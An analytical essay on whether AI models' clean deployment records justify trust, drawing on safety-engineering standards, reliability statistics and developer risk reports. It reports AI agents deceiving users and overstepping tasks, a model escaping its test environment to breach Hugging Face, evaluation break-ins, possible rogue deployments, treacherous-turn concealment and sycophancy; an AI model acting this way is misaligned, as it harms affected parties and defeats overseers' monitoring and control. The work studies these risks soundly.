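# Can failure-free deployment history justify trust in general-purpose AI models?

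## What is the argument from failure-free use, and who relies on it?

Large language models are computer programs that learn to produce text by training on very large collections of it. They run chatbots such as ChatGPT and "agents", which carry out tasks by writing code, operating software or browsing the web. The models are general-purpose, so the same model can draft letters, answer medical questions and repair databases. More than a billion people have used them, and no model is known to have caused a catastrophe, defined here as an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage on a similar scale.

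Some developers and evaluators count a history of deployment without failures as evidence that general-purpose AI models are safe. Safety engineers call this kind of claim a proven-in-use argument: an item is safe enough because it has been in service for a long time without dangerous failure. The argument relies on a failure-free record, which is a period of use in which nobody has observed a failure of the kind in question.

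In its strongest form, the argument is that enormous numbers of people have used language models in nearly every setting, including many that no tester would have thought to try, and some have worked hard to make the models misbehave. If each use carried even a modest chance of catastrophe, one would have happened by now, and none has. The chance per use must therefore be small, and as long as future use resembles past use, it is probably safe to continue. The argument has merit because laboratory tests cover only the situations their designers imagine, and a model may detect that it is being tested, while ordinary use is as varied as the people doing it. But the argument assumes that future use will resemble past use and that somebody would have noticed the failures.

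### The rule in safety engineering

Engineers have long had rules for when a clean service history may count as evidence of safety. The main ones are in two international standards, IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems in general, and ISO 26262, which adapts it to road vehicles and covers the proven-in-use argument in Part 8. Normally a manufacturer shows that a part is safe by following a prescribed development process, with hazard analysis, design reviews and tests at each stage. The proven-in-use argument is an alternative, mainly for existing parts that weren't developed under the standard. For example, a supplier that wants to put an electronic steering lock from an older car into a new one might point to the lock's record in the millions of older cars on the road instead of redoing the development work.

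The supplier has to meet four conditions. The item must be unchanged, or the supplier must show that any changes do not affect its safety-related behaviour. The new conditions of use must be similar to the old ones. The past use must be long enough for the level of risk. And the supplier must have had a reliable way of recording failures in the field, because a lack of recorded failures is not evidence of safety if drivers had no way to report faults or the company did not investigate them. IEC 61508 also restricts the argument to elements with a clearly limited and specified function, such as a steering lock, where an engineer can write down everything the element is supposed to do.

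For the most critical class of vehicle functions, which ISO 26262 labels ASIL D, the target is 1.2 billion hours of service without an observable incident. The figure comes from calculating how high a failure rate an incident-free record can rule out. A fleet of one million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would need a little over three years to accumulate those hours. An observable incident is a failure, reported to the manufacturer and caused by the part, that could have led to a breach of a safety requirement, even if nobody was hurt.

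Language models seem to meet this requirement easily. If a billion people each spent 72 minutes with a chatbot, they would reach the ASIL D total between them. How much a system has been used and whether that use is relevant are separate questions, and two terms help to distinguish them. Exposure is the amount of use behind a record, counted in hours, conversations or tasks. The operational profile is the range of inputs and situations that a system meets in use, and how often each occurs. A steering lock's profile is narrow, so one hour on the road is much like another. An hour of recipe advice and an hour of unsupervised work on a hospital's network both add to a language model's exposure, but we can learn almost nothing about the risk of the second from the first.

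Even in safety engineering, where the argument comes from, failure-free use plays only a modest part. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, compare AI with aerospace, where aircraft are safe because engineers made decisions throughout development that lower the chance of harm, not because the aircraft don't crash in tests. They criticise how AI researchers have recently used the "safety case", a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Too many of these, they argue, show only that the developer had found no problem by release day. Their criticism is about tests, but it also applies to service history. A car maker's service record covers one component of a vehicle that engineers have otherwise analysed from the design up. Nobody can yet supply that surrounding analysis for a language model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier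 AI training*, from September 2026, treats safety cases as an aspiration and concedes how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. A clean record therefore has to provide more of the evidence for safety for a model than for a steering lock.

### OpenAI and METR

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, includes the argument in its safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. The framework has a table of claims that could show that a model will not escape human control and do severe harm by itself. One claim is "value alignment", which means roughly that the model applies human values consistently, even in new settings and without instructions. As possible evidence for this claim, OpenAI lists user reports, monitoring or manual inspection of "historical model deployments" that turn up "no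 significant evidence of unexpected value alignment failures". Another claim is that the model reliably follows instructions, and large-scale use may serve as evidence for that too.

OpenAI presents these entries as illustrations, and the same table proposes that testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. But a developer need only establish "one or more" of the listed claims for each way severe harm could occur, so it could in principle rely on value alignment alone. Past deployments have a serious weakness as evidence of alignment, because a model that takes a catastrophic action only rarely, or only when the action is likely to succeed, leaves the same clean history as a model that would never take it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while weak and acts against people once it is strong enough, is the extreme version of this worry. OpenAI also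 doesn't say how much history would be enough or how good the monitoring behind it would have to be, while the engineering standards are strict about both.

The framework has a similar entry for misuse, where OpenAI would count how often users got around a model's safeguards ("jailbreaks") in past deployments. A low count is reassuring if the feared harm needs hundreds of successful attempts, but it offers little reassurance if a single competent team could cause that harm.

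OpenAI partly acknowledges the problem in a footnote, accepting that past deployments inform it about existing risks but that new kinds of severe harm may call for safeguards against things that have never happened. It goes further in the introduction, where it wrote in April 2025 that its confidence that models were safe to deploy had until then come from the models' own limitations, because even without safeguards they were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. If that is right, those limitations are enough to explain the clean record up to 2025, whether or not the models had good values. That explanation no longer holds in at least one area. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, that its Astra model had reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find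 unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

The 2025 wording probably still stands. In August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework, but it still applied the framework to Astra in September and does not appear to have published a replacement by early December 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, also lists "insights from other deployed models" as one of many inputs to risk assessment.

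Outside evaluators also use the argument, but more carefully. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic completed a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, meaning the risk that the model would act on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be, agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not been "publicly deployed for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations".

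The record is there to patch two holes that METR had found in Anthropic's case. Anthropic's alignment tests might have been less sensitive than they looked, because the model could have recognised them as tests. And Anthropic had little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do alone; the main item was a small survey of its own staff. Weeks of public use help somewhat with both. Most users are not running tests, and if the model had some startling ability, one of them would probably have found it and told the world. (Anthropic's further argument, that the model resembled an earlier one, is a different inference with its own troubles.)

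For sabotage, though, a few weeks without a major incident are weak evidence. The eight routes to catastrophe in Anthropic's report include planting hidden weaknesses in code to benefit later models and corrupting the data on which those models will train. Neither would be likely to produce a "major incident" within weeks, because the damage would come later, perhaps through another model. METR's use of the record seems reasonable as a check on surprising capabilities, but the record is much weaker evidence about slow or concealed harm.

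### Which failures count

The premise that there has been no catastrophe has so far gone unchallenged, but there have been many lesser failures, some of a worrying kind.

The broadest outside look at them is the Frontier Risk Report, which METR released in May 2026. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to confidential information about how the companies used them. The summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) treats it as plausible that the companies' own internal agents were both able and inclined to set up a small "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without any person knowing about it or having allowed it. They could not have hidden a sizeable one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible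 within months. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived users or overstepped their bounds to finish the work or appear to have finished it. However, METR knew of no agent taking egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

For the report, METR also compiled *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public catalogue of 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. Eighteen came from METR's own capability tests, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR believes that most of these 24 happened in real use. In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone about it, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled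 its monitors or erased the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case if the companies had applied it.

These numbers do not give a failure rate. METR picked the most interesting of the more than 100 cheating solutions it found in its own tests, and nobody knows how many tasks passed without incident for each public case. METR also warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

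More serious failures came to light that summer. An unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real-world systems during evaluations. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it thought riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. It has since widened its monitoring, which uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models. Keeping good records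 of failure takes substantial computing power, which is one reason to doubt that older records are complete.

A defender of the argument can answer that these break-ins happened in testing and so are not part of the service record. This answer has some merit, since a car maker does not count crash tests against a part's history in the field. But crash tests are confined to the test site, while the models entered real systems that belonged to other people. OpenAI's own framework also gives an attempt to escape a container as an example of evidence against the claim that a model follows instructions.

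Whether the record is failure-free depends on what counts as a failure. OpenAI alone uses two thresholds. In its Preparedness Framework, "severe harm" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its Frontier Governance Framework includes the risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. A record can be free of failures by the higher threshold but disputed under the lower one, because people will disagree about what counts as a material contribution. The car industry counts failures that could have led to harm. By that measure the record is plainly not clean, since the Hugging Face breach would count and some of METR's 44 cases probably would too.

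Counting only catastrophes omits most of the information that a safety engineer would use. Engineers also count near misses because fatal accidents are too rare to learn from quickly enough. Lesser failures do not prove that a catastrophe is coming, and some of the evidence about them is reassuring. METR found that the companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, though the systems varied in quality.

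A general-purpose model fails one requirement of IEC 61508 because it has no clearly limited and specified function. It meets some of the four main conditions better than others, and seems strongest on exposure. The recording of failures has improved but still depends heavily on developers, who choose what to disclose. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme from September 2026, began with six reports covering the previous six months.

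| Condition for a steering lock | Position of a general-purpose model |
|---|---|
| The item is unchanged | Developers replace models often and alter safeguards and tools as well |
| The conditions of use are similar | Users choose the tasks, and agents work with growing access and independence |
| Exposure is large enough | Enormous in total, but spread over many models and mostly over harmless tasks |
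| Failures are reliably recorded | Monitoring has had gaps, and much of the reporting is voluntary |

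## How much can use without failure prove statistically?

Of the conditions, exposure seems the easiest for language models to meet. But a short statistical formula shows how high the failure rate could still be after a period of use without failure, and the result is less reassuring than the number of users suggests.

### The rule of three

Suppose that every conversation with a model has the same small chance p of causing a catastrophe, whatever happens in the others. One conversation then passes safely with probability 1 − p, and n conversations all pass safely with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a long clean record would be a remarkable piece of luck. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would make the record less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives is the one for which

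(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This "rule of three" gives an upper confidence bound, meaning the highest failure rate that the record does not rule out at a stated level of confidence, in this case 95%. (At 70% confidence the 3 becomes 1.2, which is how ISO 26262 gets from a target of one incident per billion hours to 1.2 billion hours of service.)

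A billion conversations without a catastrophe therefore leave a rate of three in a billion possible. At that rate, we would expect about 30 catastrophes in the next ten billion conversations. Use could soon reach that scale, since *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the use of deployed models at billions of queries a day.

The figure of 30 is an upper bound, and the true rate could be far lower or even zero. Drug regulators ask companies to apply the same rule to side effects that never appeared in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. But anyone who believes the true rate is far below 30 needs a reason other than the failure-free record.

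A large volume of past use is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a similar volume lies ahead. Suppose people have held v conversations a year for T years without a catastrophe. The bound per conversation is 3/(vT), and multiplying by v gives a bound of 3/T catastrophes a year, which doesn't depend on the number of conversations. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and four years without a catastrophe would not rule out a rate of up to three every four years. The bound is even higher at today's level of use, because use has grown so much that most of the conversations are recent.

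### Failures that nobody notices

The rule of three is valid only if somebody would have noticed any failure. If people would notice only a fraction d of failures, the chance that a conversation produces a known failure falls from p to pd, and the upper bound on p rises from 3/n to 3/(nd). If they would notice one failure in ten, a billion conversations with no known failure give the same bound as 100 million in which every failure would have been noticed. Medical researchers face the same problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the harms of treatments, advises readers of a trial that found no harm to ask how thorough its methods of detection were, how many patients took part and for how long.

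For a catastrophe itself, d is probably close to one, since nobody would overlook thousands of deaths. But investigators might not trace the deaths to a model, and if a model helps someone build a weapon, the harm may take years to appear. For failures that precede the catastrophe, d can be very low without the developer knowing.

Anthropic gave an example in August 2026. The company runs classifiers, programs that check conversations and block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), citing the company's own risk report, says the blocking classifiers did not run between May 2025 and April 2026 on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people generated roughly 133 million exchanges there in those eleven months. A setting meant for internal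 use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious exchanges.

By the rule of three, 133 million exchanges without misuse would put the misuse rate below about one in 44 million. But while the logging was off, d was close to zero for this traffic, so the bound was too high to exclude anything. Anthropic later had a model reread every message the contractors had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or from exercises in which testers tried to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. If the rereading would have caught half of any real cases, the bound is now about one in 22 million. The review therefore recovered much of the lost evidence, which was possible only because the raw transcripts still existed.

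The gap also affects how much to trust the rest of the record. Anthropic's previous risk report, in February, did not consider these platforms as a possible source of risk, and the company now thinks other gaps are more likely. It was also slow to discover that its models had broken into real websites during evaluations. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company noticed the break-ins only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. The office of US Representative Casar has since asked whether Anthropic can affirm that the three incidents it found in a review of 141,006 runs were the only ones.

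### The next billion uses

People deciding whether to keep using a system mostly want to know how likely it is to get through the next stretch of use without failing. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini calculated this for an assessor who starts with no idea of p, the probability of failure on each use, and so treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). Averaged over those values, the chance of n uses without failure is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of 2n is 1/(2n + 1). If the first n uses succeed, the chance that the next n will too is the second figure divided by the first, or (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is almost exactly 50% for large n.

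So a billion failure-free conversations would give an even chance that the next billion will also be failure-free, but only about a 9% chance that the next ten billion will be. A failure-free record can support a moderate amount of further use of the same kind, but confidence falls quickly as the planned use exceeds the amount already recorded.

High safety targets therefore require impractical amounts of testing. Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued this for life-critical software in 1993. To show that a flight-control program fails less than once in a billion hours, the rule of three requires three billion hours without failure, which would take a single machine more than 340,000 years. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made the same calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Road accidents in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in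 2013, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years. Language models accumulate use much faster than cars do, but the more they are used, the lower their failure rate per use must be to keep catastrophes below one a century. Showing that they meet that target would still take 300 years without a catastrophe at a constant level of use.

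### Other reasons for trust

The 50% figure depends on a uniform prior. Before anyone has used the model, this prior gives an even chance that a conversation is more likely than not to end in catastrophe, which nobody believes. Another assessor might treat each tenfold range of failure rates as equally likely, from certain failure down to one failure in a million billion conversations. After the same billion clean conversations, that assessor would put the chance of another clean billion at about 95%. Both priors are meant to express ignorance, and we cannot tell from the record which is right.

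Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, is a way around this. The assessor states only the few prior beliefs that the evidence can justify, and the method uses whichever prior consistent with them gives the most pessimistic conclusion. Suppose an engineer can justify 90% confidence, before any use, that a system is free of dangerous faults, and the system then completes n uses without failure. The method assigns the remaining 10% to the failure rate that makes the outlook worst. A system with a very high rate would probably have failed already, and one with a very low rate would be unlikely to fail soon, so the worst rate lies in between, at about 0.7 failures per n uses. Even with that rate, the probability that the next n uses will also be free of failure is at least 97%. This minimum falls to 83% if the initial confidence is 50%, and to 48%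 if it is 10%.

Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Strigini used this kind of reasoning to justify a cautious rollout of self-driving cars, an approach they called "bootstrapping" confidence. The operator starts with limited use and expands as the clean record grows, keeping each step small compared with the existing record. AI companies already do something similar when they release a model to a small group first. With 90% initial confidence, the risk of a failure in the next n/10 uses after n failure-free ones is below 0.4%, compared with about 9% under the uniform prior. This is the best statistical argument against the pessimism of the 50% result, but nearly all the reassurance comes from the initial 90% confidence.

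For a language model, that initial confidence would have to rest on something other than the clean record, or the assessor would count the same evidence twice. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) contrasts two cases. Software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency may be simple enough to contain no faults. Software that drives a car relies on machine learning and performs a complex task, so nobody should expect it to be free of faults. A language model is much closer to the driving software. An assessor could still argue that its faults, though numerous, cannot lead to a catastrophe, perhaps because the model lacks the necessary abilities or because external barriers limit what it can reach. A detailed understanding of its internal workings might also support this argument, if researchers had one. Lack of ability has been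 the most convincing of these grounds so far, but it weakens as models become more capable.

### Uses that fail together

The formulas so far treat each use as a separate trial. But every copy of a model runs on the same learned numbers, or weights, and has the same faults. This matters if whatever triggers a fault turns up everywhere at once, rather than at random in one conversation at a time. That could happen when a new way around the safeguards spreads online or a developer connects millions of agents to a new tool. The copies would all succeed before that day and might all fail afterwards, so a billion earlier conversations may contain little more evidence than a thousand.

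Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, added this doubt to the calculation. Their model has two unknowns, the chance x that any given use fails and the chance λ that a use fails when the previous one did. Uses are independent if λ equals x, and successes and failures come in runs if λ is higher. If λ is 1, the first outcome repeats forever, so the chance of a clean record is 1 − x however long the record is. A system with a failure rate of one in 10,000 would then have a 99.99% chance of passing a million tests in a row.

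Salako and Zhao applied this to a target from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which allowed a safety system fewer than one failure per 10,000 demands. They imagined assessors who thought there was only a 5% chance that outcomes came in runs. At first the assessors' confidence grew almost as fast as if the tests were independent. Its growth then slowed, and after reaching a peak it eventually fell towards zero, even though no test had failed. After enough tests, even a good system with a tiny failure rate should have failed at least once, so the lack of failures is better explained by tests that are too alike or too easy, or by failures that nobody is detecting.

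This is a worst case by design. It means that more of the same use eventually stops helping and that other evidence is needed, not that people should trust a model less with every year without failure. If the system might be completely free of faults, confidence levels off instead of falling. An assessor who starts out 70% sure that the system is fault-free, with the same 5% doubt about runs, can never get above about 93% confidence. In some cases, a few isolated failures would justify more confidence than none, because they suggest that the successes are not all one long run. Engineers can learn this way only when the failures are small enough to tolerate.

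### Estimating failures that have not happened yet

A failure-free record counts every safe conversation equally, though some may have come close to failure. A model picks its words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal 999 times and dangerous instructions once. Jones and colleagues account for these near misses by measuring each request's "elicitation probability", the chance that it produces a given bad behaviour. When the behaviour is a specific answer, they can calculate this chance from the probabilities the model assigns to the answer's words, even if no test has produced it.

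These small probabilities add up. If a million requests each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of getting at least one is about 63%. But most of the risk often comes from a few unusually effective requests, and a small test will probably miss the worst of them. Jones and colleagues use extrapolation to estimate how likely the worst requests are to produce a dangerous answer. They measure the elicitation probability p of each of, say, 1,000 test requests and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values. They then plot each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. Statistical theory suggests that for many distributions the top of this plot is close to a straight line. They fit a line to the ten points, which cover the top 1% to the top 0.1% of requests, and extend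 it to the top 0.001%. This gives the expected score of the worst of 100,000 requests, which they convert back into a probability.

The team tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all their settings, some with as few as 100 requests, the figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from the whole set of requests. The team also forecast with good accuracy how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions, though they admit that a model may behave differently in open-ended work.

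This method improves on counting failures because two models with equally clean records can have very different scores. But the forecasts reached at most about three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, using a line fitted to ten points. Covering a day's use of a popular model would mean extending that line by several more orders of magnitude. The method also assumes that future requests will come from the same mix as the test requests, but attackers adapt and users find new uses. It also works only if someone can recognise the behaviour in a single answer. A chlorine recipe is easy to check for, but a catastrophe could take an agent hundreds of steps that each look harmless, or depend on a model that behaves well whenever it might be caught.

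A system may also fail in ways that nobody has thought to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a way to bound the chance that the next input will produce a kind of failure not yet seen. The bound changes as results come in, and testers can stop once it falls below a threshold they chose in advance. It has to depend on the results because a system could have a vast number of different faults, each too rare for testers to see often, that together are quite likely to cause a failure. Like the rule of three, the basic version requires inputs drawn independently from an unchanging mix, so it does not cover new kinds of use.

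### Histories without survivors

Human extinction could never appear in a record of failures, because nobody would be left to keep the record. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this biases estimates of extinction risk ("anthropic" here refers to the conditions for observers to exist, not to the company). People can only look back on histories that they survived, so their past will look safe even if the danger was high. Teruji Thomas replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that there is no such bias. Survival is more likely if the risk is low, so people who find themselves alive after a past without catastrophe still have some evidence that the risk was low. Thomas's argument seems stronger, but the dispute matters little for language models, because most of the catastrophes at issue, including those that kill thousands of people,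 would leave billions of witnesses.

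## Does one model's record carry over to the next model and to new uses?

The calculations so far assume that a system stays the same and keeps doing the same kind of work. Neither assumption holds for language models. Developers replace or retrain them every few months, and the new version may have faults that its predecessor lacked. Each generation can also do more than the last, so a new model may succeed in causing harm that earlier models could not. And people keep finding new uses for these models, which may expose faults that the old uses never triggered.

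### What engineers do after a change

Software engineers face a simple form of the problem whenever they repair a fault. Suppose a safety system must fail on fewer than one in 10,000 demands (occasions when it has to act). By the rule of three, 30,000 demands without failure would show this with 95% confidence. If the system fails on demand 1,000 and engineers fix the fault, they could treat the repaired system as new and restart the count of 30,000. This looks strict because it discards 999 successes.

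Bev Littlewood and David Wright showed in *Some Conservative Stopping Rules for the Operational Testing of Safety-Critical Software* (1997) that this can be too lenient, because it discards the failure as well. The fix may not have worked, so it is safer to assume that reliability has not improved and to keep counting the failure. A system with one failure on its record needs about 47,400 demands in total for the same confidence. If the failure came on demand 1,000, the engineers would have to run 46,400 more. If it came on demand 29,000, another 18,400 would be enough.

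Worse, a fix can introduce a new fault. In ordinary software, engineers limit that risk by changing a few lines and checking everything that depends on them. But retraining a language model can change billions of weights at once, and nobody can tell from the weights which behaviours have changed.

*Arguing Safety of an Improved Autonomous Vehicle from Safe Operation Before the Change* (2022), by Robab Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Kizito Salako and Lorenzo Strigini, examines when a self-driving car's record before a change can support a claim about the car after the change. It uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which the old record helps only if the assessor also has grounds to believe that the change did no harm. Suppose an assessor who has seen the old record is 95% confident that the old version met its target and 90% confident that the new version is no worse. In the worst case, the 5%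 and 10% chances of being wrong do not overlap, which leaves only 85% confidence that the new version meets the target. More driving by the old version could raise this minimum towards 90% but never past it. A very good old record also makes it harder to believe that the new version is no worse, because the new version has to match a higher standard.

OpenAI's update of GPT-4o in April 2025 shows how a modest change can go wrong. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for almost a year and had already been updated several times. The new version, which reached users on 24 and 25 April, was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened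 another signal that had kept flattery in check. It had also combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. The standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead.

Hundreds of millions of people had used the earlier versions, but their experience gave no warning about this one. Sycophancy is far less serious than a catastrophe, and people could see it in ordinary conversation. Still, the product's behaviour changed within days while its name stayed the same, so an assessor who counted use by product name would have credited the new version with the old versions' record.

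An alternative is to count models instead of conversations. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* lists 19 Claude models released since March 2023. If each were an independent draw from the same development process, and none had caused a catastrophe, the chance that the next one would could still be as high as 15%, at 95% confidence. This upper bound is crude, and the assumption behind it is doubtful because the process keeps changing and the early models were too weak to cause a catastrophe. Still, billions of conversations with 19 models provide only 19 observations of how models turn out. To justify an estimate much below 15%, a developer has to argue that the new model closely resembles its predecessors.

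### Anthropic's continuity argument

Anthropic has made the most explicit attempt to carry one model's record over to the next. In its continuity argument, the company infers that a new model is safe because people widely used similar earlier models without seeing signs of dangerous goals. Anthropic (2025) included a section on "Post-Deployment Continuity" in an October pilot report on Claude Opus 4, by which time the company had already released newer models.

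In the February 2026 report, Anthropic looked for "coherent misaligned goals", which a model would pursue across many situations while trying to hide them. It argued that people had used Opus 4.5 and earlier models so widely, including for fairly high-stakes work, that such goals would probably have produced warning signs. Nobody had seen any, so Anthropic concluded that its way of building models probably does not tend to produce such goals. It considered a dramatic change in Opus 4.6 unlikely because the model was similar enough to Opus 4.5 in training and capability, and thought it would probably have caught a smaller change.

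Anthropic said this was "not a fully general form of argument" and could not clear all its future models in advance. The earlier model must have had similar training and must not be dramatically less capable than the new one. Its use must also have revealed no significant warning signs, even though the developer could see much of that use and researchers were actively looking for problems. Someone who secretly tampered with the training data could still change a model's goals even if the developer had changed nothing, a risk Anthropic could reduce but not rule out.

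These conditions resemble the ones for a steering lock, except that they require "similar" instead of "unchanged". How well Opus 4.5 met the visibility condition is debatable. Inside the company, an automated monitor checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude made for more than 90% of employees. It raised about 10,000 flags a week. Other models filtered and summarised them, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. The monitor did well in trials, catching 91% of 187 simulated attacks in one set. For use outside the company, Anthropic depended more on complaints, social media and the dozens of researchers who study its models. That should be enough to catch a model that misbehaves often and openly. But Opus 4.5 had been public for only about ten weeks when Opus 4.6 replaced it, and Anthropic considered the possibility that harmful acts could go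 unnoticed for many months.

Opus 4.5 and its predecessors also ran or scored many of the alignment tests on Opus 4.6. Anthropic trusted their scores mainly because staff had spent dozens of hours checking them, but also because Opus 4.5 had behaved well in use. If that record was misleading, the test results for Opus 4.6 may be less reliable too, so the record and the test results are not fully independent evidence.

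METR objected that the two models were not similar enough for the behaviour of Opus 4.5 to give strong assurance about Opus 4.6. It had confidential information about the changes in scale and training, as well as its own measurements, which it called very uncertain. If Anthropic believed that such changes leave alignment intact, METR wanted empirical evidence, such as earlier experiments in which similar changes had little effect on behaviour.

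METR classed this as a minor issue because Anthropic had other evidence and the overall conclusion did not depend on this step. But the request is reasonable. A developer could train versions of a model that differ by a known amount in scale or data, then give them all the same alignment tests. The GPT-4o update is a reason to test this rather than assume the answer. These experiments would let developers measure how similar the models are instead of relying on judgement, though they would miss any differences the tests can't detect.

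Two months later, in April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gave the continuity argument less weight because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 was larger than between previous releases. Anthropic still thought the argument had some force, since the parts of development that matter most for alignment had changed less. The larger jump also weakened another piece of evidence. Anthropic's researchers had tried to train misaligned models on purpose and found that small changes to normal training did not easily produce subtle or coherent misalignment. But they had worked with much weaker models than Mythos Preview, so the finding might not apply to it.

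Anthropic described Mythos Preview as apparently its best-aligned release so far, yet rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Both can be true because the model was more capable and worked more independently. Anthropic released it only to selected customers, which lowered the immediate risk but also meant that fewer people would add to the record that could support an argument about the next model.

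By August this argument had become one of four supports for a broader claim. In that month's *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that the current models are very unlikely to have "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", meaning dangerous tendencies that nobody has found and that would show up across a wide range of situations. Claim 3.1 is that experience with earlier models makes such misalignment unlikely. The other three supports are attempts to train misaligned models deliberately, the details of the training process and the alignment tests. Anthropic also listed as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale", in which case a clean record for a smaller model would be a poor guide to a larger one.

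The August report covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2, and the gap between them depends on the measure. thezvi notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on a general capability index, about a month of progress, but scored 62.8% to Mythos 5's 50.3% on a test of how well it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that the company was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. The continuity argument requires that the older model was not dramatically less capable, which becomes hard to check once both models are near the top of the scale.

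Anthropic also raised its overall rating from "very low" to "low". The jump to Model 2 can't explain this, since it was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, including three break-ins during its own evaluations, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. The delay in finding these break-ins shows that serious misbehaviour could go unnoticed, which weakens every argument from the absence of warning signs, though the break-ins don't show that the models had coherent dangerous goals. thezvi accepted the claim about pervasive misalignment on the assumption that Model 2 is like other Claude models in this respect, which is what the continuity argument is supposed to justify.

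### Growing capability

A jump in capability can raise the risk even if the new model has the same goals as the old one. In April, Anthropic split the risk into two parts: a model has to attempt something harmful, and the attempt has to succeed. A record without catastrophes only puts an upper limit on the product of these two probabilities. Suppose the record limits catastrophes to three per billion conversations, and the old model's attempts would have succeeded only once in a million times. The old model could then have attempted harm in as many as one in every 330 or so conversations. If a new model attempts harm just as often but succeeds once in a hundred times, the limit rises to 30,000 catastrophes per billion conversations.

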